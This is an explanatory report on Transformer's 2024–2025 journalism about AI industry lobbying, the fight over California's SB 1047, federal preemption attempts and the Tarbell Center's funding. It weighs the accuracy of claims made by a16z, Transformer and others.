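# Transformer's reporting on AI industry lobbying, super PACs and federal preemption, 2024–2025

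## Transformer, its funding and how political influence works in the United States

Transformer is an online publication about the politics of artificial intelligence. The journalist Shakeel Hashim started it in 2024 as a weekly newsletter and edits it from London. It is unrelated to the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an American charity that pays for reporting on AI, publishes it. Congress passed no general AI law in 2024 or 2025, and state legislatures, including California's and New York's, wrote their own bills. AI companies and investors tried to defeat those bills or have the federal government override them. Transformer reported on that effort repeatedly, focusing mostly on the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, and on people at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

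Most of Transformer's money comes from a foundation that also pays for AI safety work and advocacy. Transformer's backers therefore often want rules that the companies it covers oppose.

### Hashim and the newsletter

Hashim came to AI from business journalism. He worked at the tech site Protocol and the finance newsletter Finimize, then became news editor at The Economist. He left that job to run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, as Talking Biz News noted at the time. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its adherents consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most pressing problems. Hashim also advised several AI safety organisations on communications.

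Transformer's founder told readers in the statement introducing the newsletter that he believed in regulating AI, that he did not believe in hiding his opinions for the sake of "objectivity", and that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, helped to pay for his post at Tarbell. He wrote that neither organisation had any editorial control, "but the potential for bias is there".

The early newsletter was mostly Hashim's digest of the week's AI news, with a regular "Influence" section on lobbying and political money. In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, a January 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hashim says the digest should be "as comprehensive as possible, but as fast as possible", with about a sentence on each item, for readers in AI, journalism and government who could not keep up with the news. In his own reporting, he wanted to draw attention to neglected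 subjects and set down arguments that he thought good but that nobody had yet put simply, such as the case for compute thresholds. These are rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

In the same answer, Hashim discussed the lobbying against SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. He told Filan that people were arguing about the campaign on Twitter and that he wanted "a more concrete, well-reported thing" that explained what was going on. He and the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote about what he called very misleading claims about the bill by a16z and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Filan interviewed him at a workshop for alignment researchers and did not ask about Transformer's backers. The interview is useful mainly because Hashim says openly that he chose subjects by looking for gaps in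 the coverage and for arguments he agreed with. Even if readers accept every fact in the stories he chose because he agreed with the argument, they may wonder about the stories he passed over.

In September 2025 Transformer relaunched, changing from what its announcement called "a (mostly) one-person, once-a-week newsletter" to a team covering "the power and politics of AI". It kept its weekly digest. Jasper Jackson, formerly of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, became managing editor. Celia Ford, a neuroscientist by training who had written for Vox and Wired, joined as a reporter in the Bay Area. Her first article covered the fight over SB 53, California's transparency bill for developers of the most advanced models. Jamie Condliffe took charge of a new section for outside opinion. A 2025 fundraising appeal by the Tarbell Center put Transformer's readership at more than 6,000 subscribers,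 set a target of over 40,000, and listed the New York Times, Politico and the Financial Times among the outlets that had cited its work.

### The money and the rules

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* lists Coefficient Giving as the publication's main funder. Hashim's launch statement called the foundation Open Philanthropy, which was its name until late 2025. It began as a way to give away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

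The foundation supported Tarbell before Transformer existed. Open Philanthropy's site recorded a grant of $575,000 to Training for Good, a non-profit that then ran the Tarbell Fellowship for early-career journalists. A later version of the entry, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, dates the grant to September 2023 and lists it as $999,000, with a note that the amount changed in February 2025. Both versions class the grant as part of "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". This wording helps critics of the arrangement because it describes funding for journalism as a way to enlarge a community with a particular concern.

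Later grants were far bigger. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, compiles a database from public sources, and its entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists about $26.0 million in gifts to Tarbell between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million of that, or 89 per cent, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.1 million. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave $150,000, in 2024 according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. These sums cover everything Tarbell does, including fellowships and grants to other newsrooms, and do not show how much reached Transformer.

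Under Transformer's rules, funders take no part in choosing stories and do not see or influence the text. The publication discloses the relationship whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. It takes no advertising or sponsorship. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly. When an article criticises a person or a company, the reporter must give them a chance to respond to the claims before publication and reflect their answer fairly. Corrections include a note of what changed.

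The disclosure rule applies to articles about Coefficient Giving, so an article about a16z's campaign against a state bill doesn't have to mention the foundation, even if the foundation has paid groups on the other side of that bill. The rule also doesn't cover experts who work for one of the foundation's many grantees rather than for the foundation itself. Readers have to look at the funding page to learn about these ties.

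### The dispute over Tarbell's fellowships

Public criticism of Tarbell's money has focused on its fellowships, in which it trains journalists for three months and then pays their salaries for nine months in another newsroom. In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that had criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published in Semafor, revealed that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the story's author was a Tarbell fellow and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helped to fund Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure. According to Tani, OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the story, not by the reporting. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor. Semafor had itself briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

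The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* argued more broadly that donors with a cause were buying extra coverage while newsrooms were cutting staff. NBC, for example, took on its fellow a month before major layoffs. The conservative paper reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics. The number of fellows rose from seven in 2024 to sixteen in 2025.

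The review is thin evidence of slant. The Washington Examiner gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat. Its list of suspect subjects included deepfakes, cheating with AI and the electricity use of data centres, which reporters with no link to effective altruism regularly cover. The newspaper also conceded that fellows' work goes through the host newsroom's usual fact-checking. Tarbell's call for applicants to its 2025 class is stronger evidence. It described ideal applicants as people "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence", although Tarbell said on its website that it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

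Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, answered that a "strict firewall" separates the centre's funding from what fellows write, and that fellows and their editors have complete autonomy. He found it "telling" that OpenAI attacked the reporting without addressing its factual findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of Time, told Tani that the foundation had no involvement in coverage decisions. She said it believes AI has great potential and may also carry unprecedented risks, which she called a common-sense view that leaders of both parties share. Tani judged that the fellows had produced real scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic, OpenAI's safety-minded rival, but that editors might still be wary of reporters whose pay comes from an organisation with a point of view.

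Neither article was about Transformer, and the argument applies somewhat differently to it. Crosson's best defence is that a fellow at NBC answers to NBC's editors, but Transformer has no outside host. Tarbell publishes it, and according to Transformer's staff page, Hashim also sits on Tarbell's leadership team, so one person has a role in both the publisher and the newsroom. In its 2025 appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center also cited the subject of Transformer's reporting as a reason to give. "Corporate lobbying operates in shadows", it warned, and its two examples were the fight over SB 1047 and Leading the Future, the super PAC network that a16z and OpenAI's president backed that August. It did not list lobbying by groups in favour of AI rules.

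Tarbell has since become a much larger funder. In October 2026, Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that it would distribute $10 million by the end of 2027. One priority is reporting on how AI companies and allied political groups influence politics and regulation, and an early grant of $250,000 goes to National Public Radio's "Power and Influence" desk (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). AI companies also fund journalism. A week earlier, OpenAI had promised another $10 million, half of it in product credits, to a Lenfest Institute fellowship programme that uses AI in local news (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*).

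Selective reporting would suggest that funding had biased Transformer's coverage, for example if it reported all of a16z's political spending but ignored that of Anthropic or of advocacy groups that Coefficient Giving supports. So would errors that nearly always hurt the same side, or companies' replies cut to half a line when the rules entitle them to a fair hearing. Hostile stories about a16z would not be enough, because a16z did campaign against AI bills and a reporter with no ties to anyone might well have written the same thing. Anyone can check some of these signs without guessing at motives, since lobbying totals and many campaign donations are on public record, but how much that record can settle depends on what the law makes each side disclose.

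### Lobbying, preemption and super PACs

Under federal law, lobbying is paid contact with members of Congress, their staff or senior officials about legislation or policy. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies and lobbying firms whose lobbying exceeds a modest threshold to register and to file a report within twenty days of the end of each quarter. The report lists the client, the lobbyists, the total spent or earned to the nearest $10,000, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the issues, often down to bill numbers.

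A quarterly report under the Lobbying Disclosure Act does not have to name the officials whom the lobbyists met or state which side they argued. It also does not divide the total by issue, so a company that lobbied on chip exports, copyright and AI safety reports one figure for all three. Staff who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying need not register as lobbyists, and advertising that urges the public to call Congress mostly falls outside the Act. Some filers use the tax code's definition of lobbying, which counts certain state and public campaigns, so totals are hard to compare between companies. The states keep separate registers, and California's quarterly reports are the starting point for finding out what a company spent in Sacramento.

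Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can bar states from regulating a subject even if it sets no federal rules in their place. The moratorium that Congress debated in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without creating a federal standard. A president cannot cancel state laws by order alone, so the draft executive order that leaked in November 2025 relied on lawsuits against states and conditions on federal money.

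Companies can lobby for preemption, and no separate disclosure rule covers that lobbying. Bills, amendments and recorded votes are public, but the public may not learn who wrote a clause or which company asked for it, particularly when leaders negotiate in private over what to attach to a large bill that Congress has to pass. A quarterly report may show that a firm lobbied on that bill, but not whether it wanted the clause in or out. Reporters therefore depend on leaked drafts and people who were present at the negotiations, and outsiders have much less to check their reporting against.

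Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including money from corporations. They date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* and a lower court's ruling that followed it removed the limits on independent spending. They may not give to candidates for federal office or coordinate their spending with them. They must report large purchases of advertising for or against a candidate within 48 hours, or 24 hours in the last weeks before a vote. They must also tell the Federal Election Commission the name of everyone who gives them more than $200 in a year, but these names become public more slowly. In a year without federal elections, a super PAC may file only twice, so one that starts in August can raise money until the end of January before the public learns who donated.

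Many super PACs work alongside a non-profit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which covers "social welfare" groups. Such a group can run unlimited advertisements about AI policy and can also back candidates, as long as elections are not its main activity. It usually does not have to name its donors. If it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's report names the non-profit but not its donors. The non-profit can file its annual tax return more than ten months after its financial year ends, and the public copy omits donors. Tarbell, as a charity under section 501(c)(3), may not support candidates. The law does not generally require it to publish its donors either, but its policy is to name those who give more than $10,000.

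## Reporting on lobbying: the campaign against SB 1047 and the spending figures

Transformer's 2024 reporting on lobbying centred on SB 1047, a California bill, so the federal lobbying registers contained almost nothing about it. Hashim and Lovely relied instead on public statements by a16z and its allies. Readers can check their story fairly easily because most of the argument was about the bill's wording.

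### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate passed it 32–1 in May, the Assembly passed it on 28 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Lawmakers rewrote parts of it in June and again in August, and some of the dispute arose because people were reading different versions.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 calculations and the computing power cost over $100 million. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached 10^26 by July 2024. The bill also applied to companies that fine-tuned, or further trained, someone else's covered model if they used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and spent more than $10 million.

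The bill required developers to write a safety protocol before training a covered model, guard the model against theft and make sure they could shut it down. They also had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. From 2026, the bill would also have required a yearly outside audit. The state's attorney general could sue over unsafe practices only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. Anthropic had asked for that limit, which significantly weakened the bill, according to *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings.

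### Four claims about the bill

Hashim and Lovely (2024), in *Lies and deception*, accused a16z of building its campaign on "misleading claims and outright lies". They thought the campaign relied mainly on two falsehoods: that developers would have to prove their models could never do harm, and that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI (models that anyone may download and modify). They also accused the firm of misleading people about criminal liability and the burden on startups.

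In an interview on a16z's site, partner Anjney Midha said developers must "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the listed dangers (*What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, 2024). Hashim and Lovely called this untrue, and the bill's text supports them. The version then in print required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty" (reproduced in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). Lawmakers later replaced it with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have long applied.

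Midha could have made a better argument. The bill's standard did not demand certainty, but a critic could fairly have called it unworkable. To be exempt from most of the bill's duties, a developer had to give its assurance before training the model, and the California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee dropped that exemption. Its analysis strongly favoured the bill, but it too worried that the original developer would answer for a model's safety even after others had fine-tuned it heavily, and concluded that "it is not clear that this is possible."

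Hashim and Lovely were too confident about the shutdown rule. They quoted Wiener as saying that the bill had never required developers to keep control of models no longer in their possession, and that an amendment had made this "crystal clear". The wording was still unclear after the June amendments, because the duty applied to "a covered model" and to "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) pointed out that the words about control applied only to the derivatives. Wiener's reading was more natural, since the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, which meant the rule didn't cover a copy that a stranger had downloaded. Brookings still judged the point "more ambiguous" than the other disputes, and the legislature settled it in August by adding "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model".

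Apart from the shutdown rule, open-source developers also worried that a company might fail the test of reasonable care if it published a dangerous model without restrictions. Brookings noted that users could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming*, thought compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source companies even after the amendments. Midha's argument about open source rested on this kind of legal risk and did not mention the shutdown rule.

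Hashim and Lovely treated a16z's claim about criminal liability a little unfairly. They complained that the firm had warned of "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers" without explaining that only people who intentionally lied to the government would face prosecution. The introduction to the same interview does explain, though loosely, that misrepresenting a model's abilities to the new regulator "could land a developer in jail for perjury". Hashim and Lovely did not quote Midha's much worse answer in the interview, in which he attacked the idea of criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad". The bill contained no such liability.

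Wiener had already corrected the record in July. Y Combinator, a startup incubator, had told founders they could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that "good faith mistakes are not perjury". a16z answered that executives would have to swear to vague predictions about risk, and that a prosecutor might later say they had left something out. The danger was small, because prosecutors rarely bring perjury cases and have to show that the person knew the statement was false. The objection to the drafting was still legitimate, and lawmakers replaced the perjury clause with ordinary civil liability.

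On startups, Midha dismissed the $100 million threshold because nobody knew whether it included salaries or the cost of data. The bill already specified that it counted the cost of computing power, at the market price of cloud services. In its August letter, a16z correctly said that the fine-tuning rule had a computing threshold but no minimum cost. But it wrongly claimed that anyone with access to a covered model who "modifies it in any way will be subject to the law". The bill defined a developer as someone who trained or fine-tuned a model with enormous amounts of computing power. The firm also warned that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. But companies had trained those models from scratch, and the threshold applied only to further training of a model that the bill already covered.

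The firm had a narrower point about its own investments, because several startups it backed had each raised well over $100 million to train models, and one of them might eventually have crossed the bill's threshold. Most people who hear that a bill will crush small businesses don't think of companies with that much funding.

### Whether a16z lied

Hashim and Lovely showed that a16z made false statements, but to call them lies, they also needed to show that the firm knew they were false. Their best evidence concerns a different statement, a16z's 2023 claim to President Biden that the "black box" problem (the difficulty of seeing how AI models reach their answers) had been "resolved". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later retracted this claim. Hashim and Lovely described the retraction as "confessing the lie", but the claim may have been an honest mistake.

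a16z plainly knew by 2 August that Midha's claim was wrong, because its chief legal officer quoted the words about "full certainty" in the firm's letter. There the firm dropped the claim and complained instead that "reasonable assurance" was vague. This suggests that a16z was careless in June and more careful once lawyers were involved, although it does not seem to have corrected Midha.

Hashim and Lovely reported that a16z and Casado had not responded to a request for comment. They did not mention the fourteen-page letter a16z had sent weeks earlier. By the end of August, lawmakers had acted on four subjects raised in the letter. They changed the shutdown definition, set a minimum cost for fine-tuning, removed the perjury clause and exempted safety protocols from public records requests. Others had pressed for some of the same changes, so a16z cannot take all the credit, but Transformer's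 readers would not have learned that the firm had made any serious objections. Hashim and Lovely did acknowledge a reasonable case against the bill, which they credited to the writers Timothy Lee and Dean Ball.

The National Venture Capital Association's criticism of the bill was more out of date than a16z's. On 6 August, NVCA (2024) objected to rules on "hazardous capability", a term that lawmakers had cut from the bill in June. It also placed the new regulator in a department that the committee had already moved it out of. Its broader complaints, that small teams struggle with compliance and that states might produce a patchwork of rules, did not depend on the version of the bill. In September, after the final amendments, the association asked Newsom to veto the bill.

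Casado has since confirmed how large a part a16z played. At a conference that December, he said that as a venture capitalist he was biased and should not lead the debate, "but in that case I was actually driving the conversation" (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*).

### From a16z to Congress and OpenAI

According to Hashim and Lovely, a16z's claims were "laundered" through more reputable people, starting with Fei-Fei Li, until politicians repeated them as fact. In an opinion piece for Fortune on 6 August, Li (2024) wrote that the "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community". Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill on 15 August. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, opposed it within days, calling it "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy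 Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. OpenAI sent its own letter on 21 August.

The later links are well documented because most of these people cited one another. Lovely found in *With Newsom's veto, big tech beats democracy* that the House members and Pelosi both cited Li. Pelosi also cited the House members, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the House members.

The claim that a16z influenced Li's argument is an inference. The firm had invested in Li's startup, and neither Li nor Fortune disclosed this to readers, a serious omission regardless of what she believed. Li also wrote of harm to "little tech", a label a16z was promoting that summer. But the California Chamber of Commerce had raised the shutdown problem by June, and open-source developers had been complaining about it for some time. Li could have heard the argument from any of them or thought of it herself.

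One error in the House members' letter was the claim that the bill made companies follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and that this guidance did not exist yet. The same claim appears in a letter that Representative Zoe Lofgren sent Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). It did not come from a16z, as Midha, Li and the firm's lawyers had not made it. Lofgren seems to have used an old version of the bill. Until June, the bill required developers to "implement all covered guidance", including NIST's and the industry's best practices, but by August they only had to consider it.

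Hashim and Lovely relied here on Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi called the claim "incorrect on two counts", because developers did not have to follow the guidance and because NIST had published some in July. The second point is weaker than the first, since Wiener (2024) acknowledged in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that NIST had issued only a detailed draft.

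OpenAI was one of the few companies likely to train a model large enough for the bill to cover, so it could argue against the bill in its own name. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that AI safety called for federal rules and that a state law could drive talent away. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

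### The veto

Hashim argued in a Transformer opinion piece, *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, that Newsom vetoed the bill because he wanted to run for president and could not risk offending Silicon Valley. He pointed out that a16z had hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist, and that the Democratic donor Ron Conway, who held stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, had reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Google, which also opposed the bill, was a major donor to Lofgren and two of the other House members who signed the letter.

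Newsom gave different reasons in his veto message. He argued that the bill regulated models based only on their size and cost, that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the public might get a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Some of this is close to Li's complaint about an arbitrary threshold. But Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered too few models, whereas a16z had mainly attacked it for covering too many companies.

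Hashim called this reasoning "nonsensical", because a broader bill would have even less chance of passing. He had a point about the politics, but he did not establish Newsom's motive. Lobbyists and donors clearly had access to the governor, but he may have agreed with them anyway. The opposition also extended beyond Democrats close to Silicon Valley. *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill*, a summary by the law firm Covington & Burling, lists the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte among those who called for a veto. Newsom also signed 17 other AI bills that year, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

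Hashim also wrote that SB 1047 was "the only viable path to AI regulation in the near term". Newsom vetoed the bill, but he signed another AI bill, SB 53, a year to the day later.

### SB 53 and OpenAI's critics

Wiener also wrote SB 53, drawing on a report by an expert group co-led by Li that Newsom had set up after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It has no shutdown rule, requires no audits and does not make developers liable for catastrophic harm. Hashim was therefore right that California would not get a stronger law than SB 1047, but wrong that the veto had ended the chance of any law.

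OpenAI also lobbied on SB 53. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had already signed up to comparable European or federal commitments. He was asking for less than a veto, but the change could have left the state with little to enforce itself. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September.

The argument then turned to who was funding the bill's supporters. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, co-sponsored SB 53. In October its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, revealed that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home to serve him with a subpoena from OpenAI, issued in its lawsuit with Elon Musk. The subpoena sought his private communications about the bill. Kwon defended it, saying that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who funded the group. Calvin replied that Musk did not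 fund Encode.

Outsiders may reasonably ask who funds any group that lobbies, and the same question applies to Transformer. But a possible link to Musk does not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state AI safety bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the company's conduct "doesn't seem great".

### The federal totals

Anthropic and OpenAI have also been spending much more on lobbying in Washington. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's reported spending rose from $360,000 to $1.56 million, and OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million. a16z reported $1.3 million for the third quarter of 2025, a large sum for an investment firm.

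These totals don't measure hostility to regulation, because the filings don't distinguish money Anthropic spends defending state laws from money a16z spends trying to override them. Anthropic had come to spend more than OpenAI, but it supported SB 53, and in Washington it opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws and argued for strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

A company can also lobby on both sides of the same bill. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic pressed Wiener to weaken SB 1047 and won a limit on lawsuits filed before any harm had occurred. It then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

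## Reporting on federal preemption of state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Washington tried three times to override state AI laws, twice through Congress and once by executive order. Transformer covered these attempts mostly in commentary by Hashim, who openly took a side and often predicted what would happen. It also published the full draft of the executive order three weeks before President Trump signed the final version.

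### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

Republicans first put the moratorium, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in that summer's tax and budget bill. They used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 of 100 votes that most bills need in practice. The Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills, and the moratorium appeared to be one of these. In early June, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explained how the Senate Commerce Committee was trying to get round the rule by tying the moratorium to BEAD, a federal broadband funding programme, so that states wanting the money would have to comply. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told the newsletter that the bill's new spending was "a fig leaf".

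Opponents included Marjorie Taylor Greene, on the Republican right, and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. A group of 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, also asked Congress to drop the provision. Hashim wondered whether its sponsors would "come to regret" an idea that was uniting such different opponents.

Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, softened his proposal during June. His first version would have denied states that regulated AI money from a $42 billion broadband fund, while a later version would have denied them money only from a new $500 million fund, according to Insurance Journal (2025). On 29 June he reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who had criticised the moratorium. They agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on artists' voices and likenesses, provided these laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden"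 on AI.

That condition undid the deal. Late that evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) of LawAI, a legal think tank, concluded that the new text "seemingly fails to protect the laws its drafters intend to exempt" and would lead to a lot of litigation. More than 130 organisations made a similar objection in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, complaining that states would have to prove that their child safety laws were not too burdensome. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal. The moratorium already spared generally applicable laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, and R Street thought the compromise just named a few more. States would have had to go to court to resolve the disagreement.

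Hashim thought the moratorium's opponents had lost, and on the Monday he wrote on Twitter that the AI safety movement should reckon with how it "keeps losing every single major policy fight". That night Blackburn abandoned the deal. Cruz gave up too, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Hashim opened his next newsletter, Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, by admitting his mistake.

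He gave much of the credit to campaigning by AI safety groups, including LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Various advocacy groups had pointed Senate leaders to LawAI's analysis on the Monday. He also reported that Trump allies Steve Bannon and Mike Davis had called Blackburn's office. News From The States reported that Blackburn called the wording "unacceptable" because it gave states less room to protect children than her Kids Online Safety Act. Her objection fits LawAI's criticism, but it doesn't show whether the lawyers or Bannon changed her mind.

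The moratorium had more support than the lopsided vote suggests. Once Cruz endorsed its removal, senators who liked it had no reason to vote to keep it. Republicans held 53 seats, and News From The States named three Republicans expected to vote against it. If every Democrat had also opposed it, the remaining 50 Republicans could have passed it with the vice-president's tie-breaking vote, but Blackburn's defection would have left them one vote short.

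Hashim argued that the moratorium's defeat was a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept the moratorium as long as it spared laws protecting children and artists, and many of the groups fighting it cared about the same things. If the moratorium had covered only laws on extreme risks, such as SB 1047, Hashim wrote, "I bet it would have passed". He was right about Blackburn's motives, but other Republicans had broader objections. Greene complained that the moratorium was "destroying federalism", an objection that would also apply to a narrow one.

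### The defence bill

By October, two writers on AI policy, Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, were urging AI safety advocates to accept broad preemption in return for federal rules on the most advanced models. They expected the advocates' position to weaken as voters turned to child safety and jobs and as the industry's super PACs began to spend. In Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, which openly advised the safety side, Hashim called this "a terrible idea" and told "safetyists" to "show some backbone". He argued that each exemption added to win over Democrats would lose Republicans, and that groups that dropped their allies now would have none in the next fight. He suggested a smaller trade, in which Congress would set transparency rules and perhaps testing requirements for the most advanced models and preempt state laws on those subjects alone.

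The second attempt began a month later, on 17 November, when the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said he was considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Trump endorsed preemption the next day. Transformer's *Preemption isn't looking any better second time round* cited reports that Trump had met Nathan Leamer hours before the endorsement. Leamer runs Build American AI, a lobbying group linked to the super PAC network Leading the Future.

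Leamer may have influenced when Trump spoke or what he wrote, but the plan predated the meeting. Scalise had already announced it, and by the day after the endorsement the White House had drafted a nine-section executive order. In December, Hashim nonetheless relied heavily on the meeting when he predicted that Trump would be "wary of taking advice from the likes of Leamer" after such an embarrassing defeat.

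Hashim's assessment of the votes was much better. The defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so preemption could not pass without Democrats, and Brian Schatz, one of their leaders, opposed it. So did Mike Rogers, the Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, and three Republican governors. The attempt had one new advantage in Trump's public support. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* pointed out that he had made no direct public statement during the summer fight. Hashim still thought the odds were poor. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption, and lawmakers left it out. Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025) reported six days later that Trump would act on his own.

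### The draft executive order

Transformer had been the first to publish the full text of that draft order, on 19 November. The Information, Reuters and Semafor had already reported that Trump was considering it and roughly what it would do. The full text let outsiders check the wording, and LawAI had a legal analysis ready a day later.

The draft, which a reader transcribed in *Rumored Trump EO*, told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department would list objectionable state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose some of their broadband money. Other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. The Federal Communications Commission would look into a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)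 would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".

Hashim pointed out that one of the grounds for lawsuits, that state laws "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce", closely resembled an argument a16z published in September. Tech Policy Press' *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* credited him with the comparison.

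### a16z's constitutional argument

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not burden this commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law, a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) set out a16z's case, based on two principles, that some state AI bills break this rule. The first is that a state may not impose costs on interstate commerce that are "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The second is that a state may not regulate business that takes place entirely outside its borders.

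Their main example was the RAISE Act, New York's bill on the most advanced models. They argued that a Seattle developer who never dealt with anyone in New York could still have to comply, because somebody else could build a service for New Yorkers on its model. An open-source developer could not avoid this even by banning use in the state, since users can easily get around a ban.

The biggest obstacle to a16z's argument is a 2023 Supreme Court decision, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which upheld a California ban on pork from cruelly confined pigs. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, reads the decision to mean that a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favours local businesses. He notes that even the older *Pike* case concerned rules on packing cantaloupes, which the court distinguished from safety laws. a16z's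 claim that the RAISE Act would do little for safety is a policy judgement, and New York's legislature had made the opposite one. Bullock calls the argument "legally meritless" as applied to the laws the draft order singled out, though he accepts that the task force might defeat some other state law.

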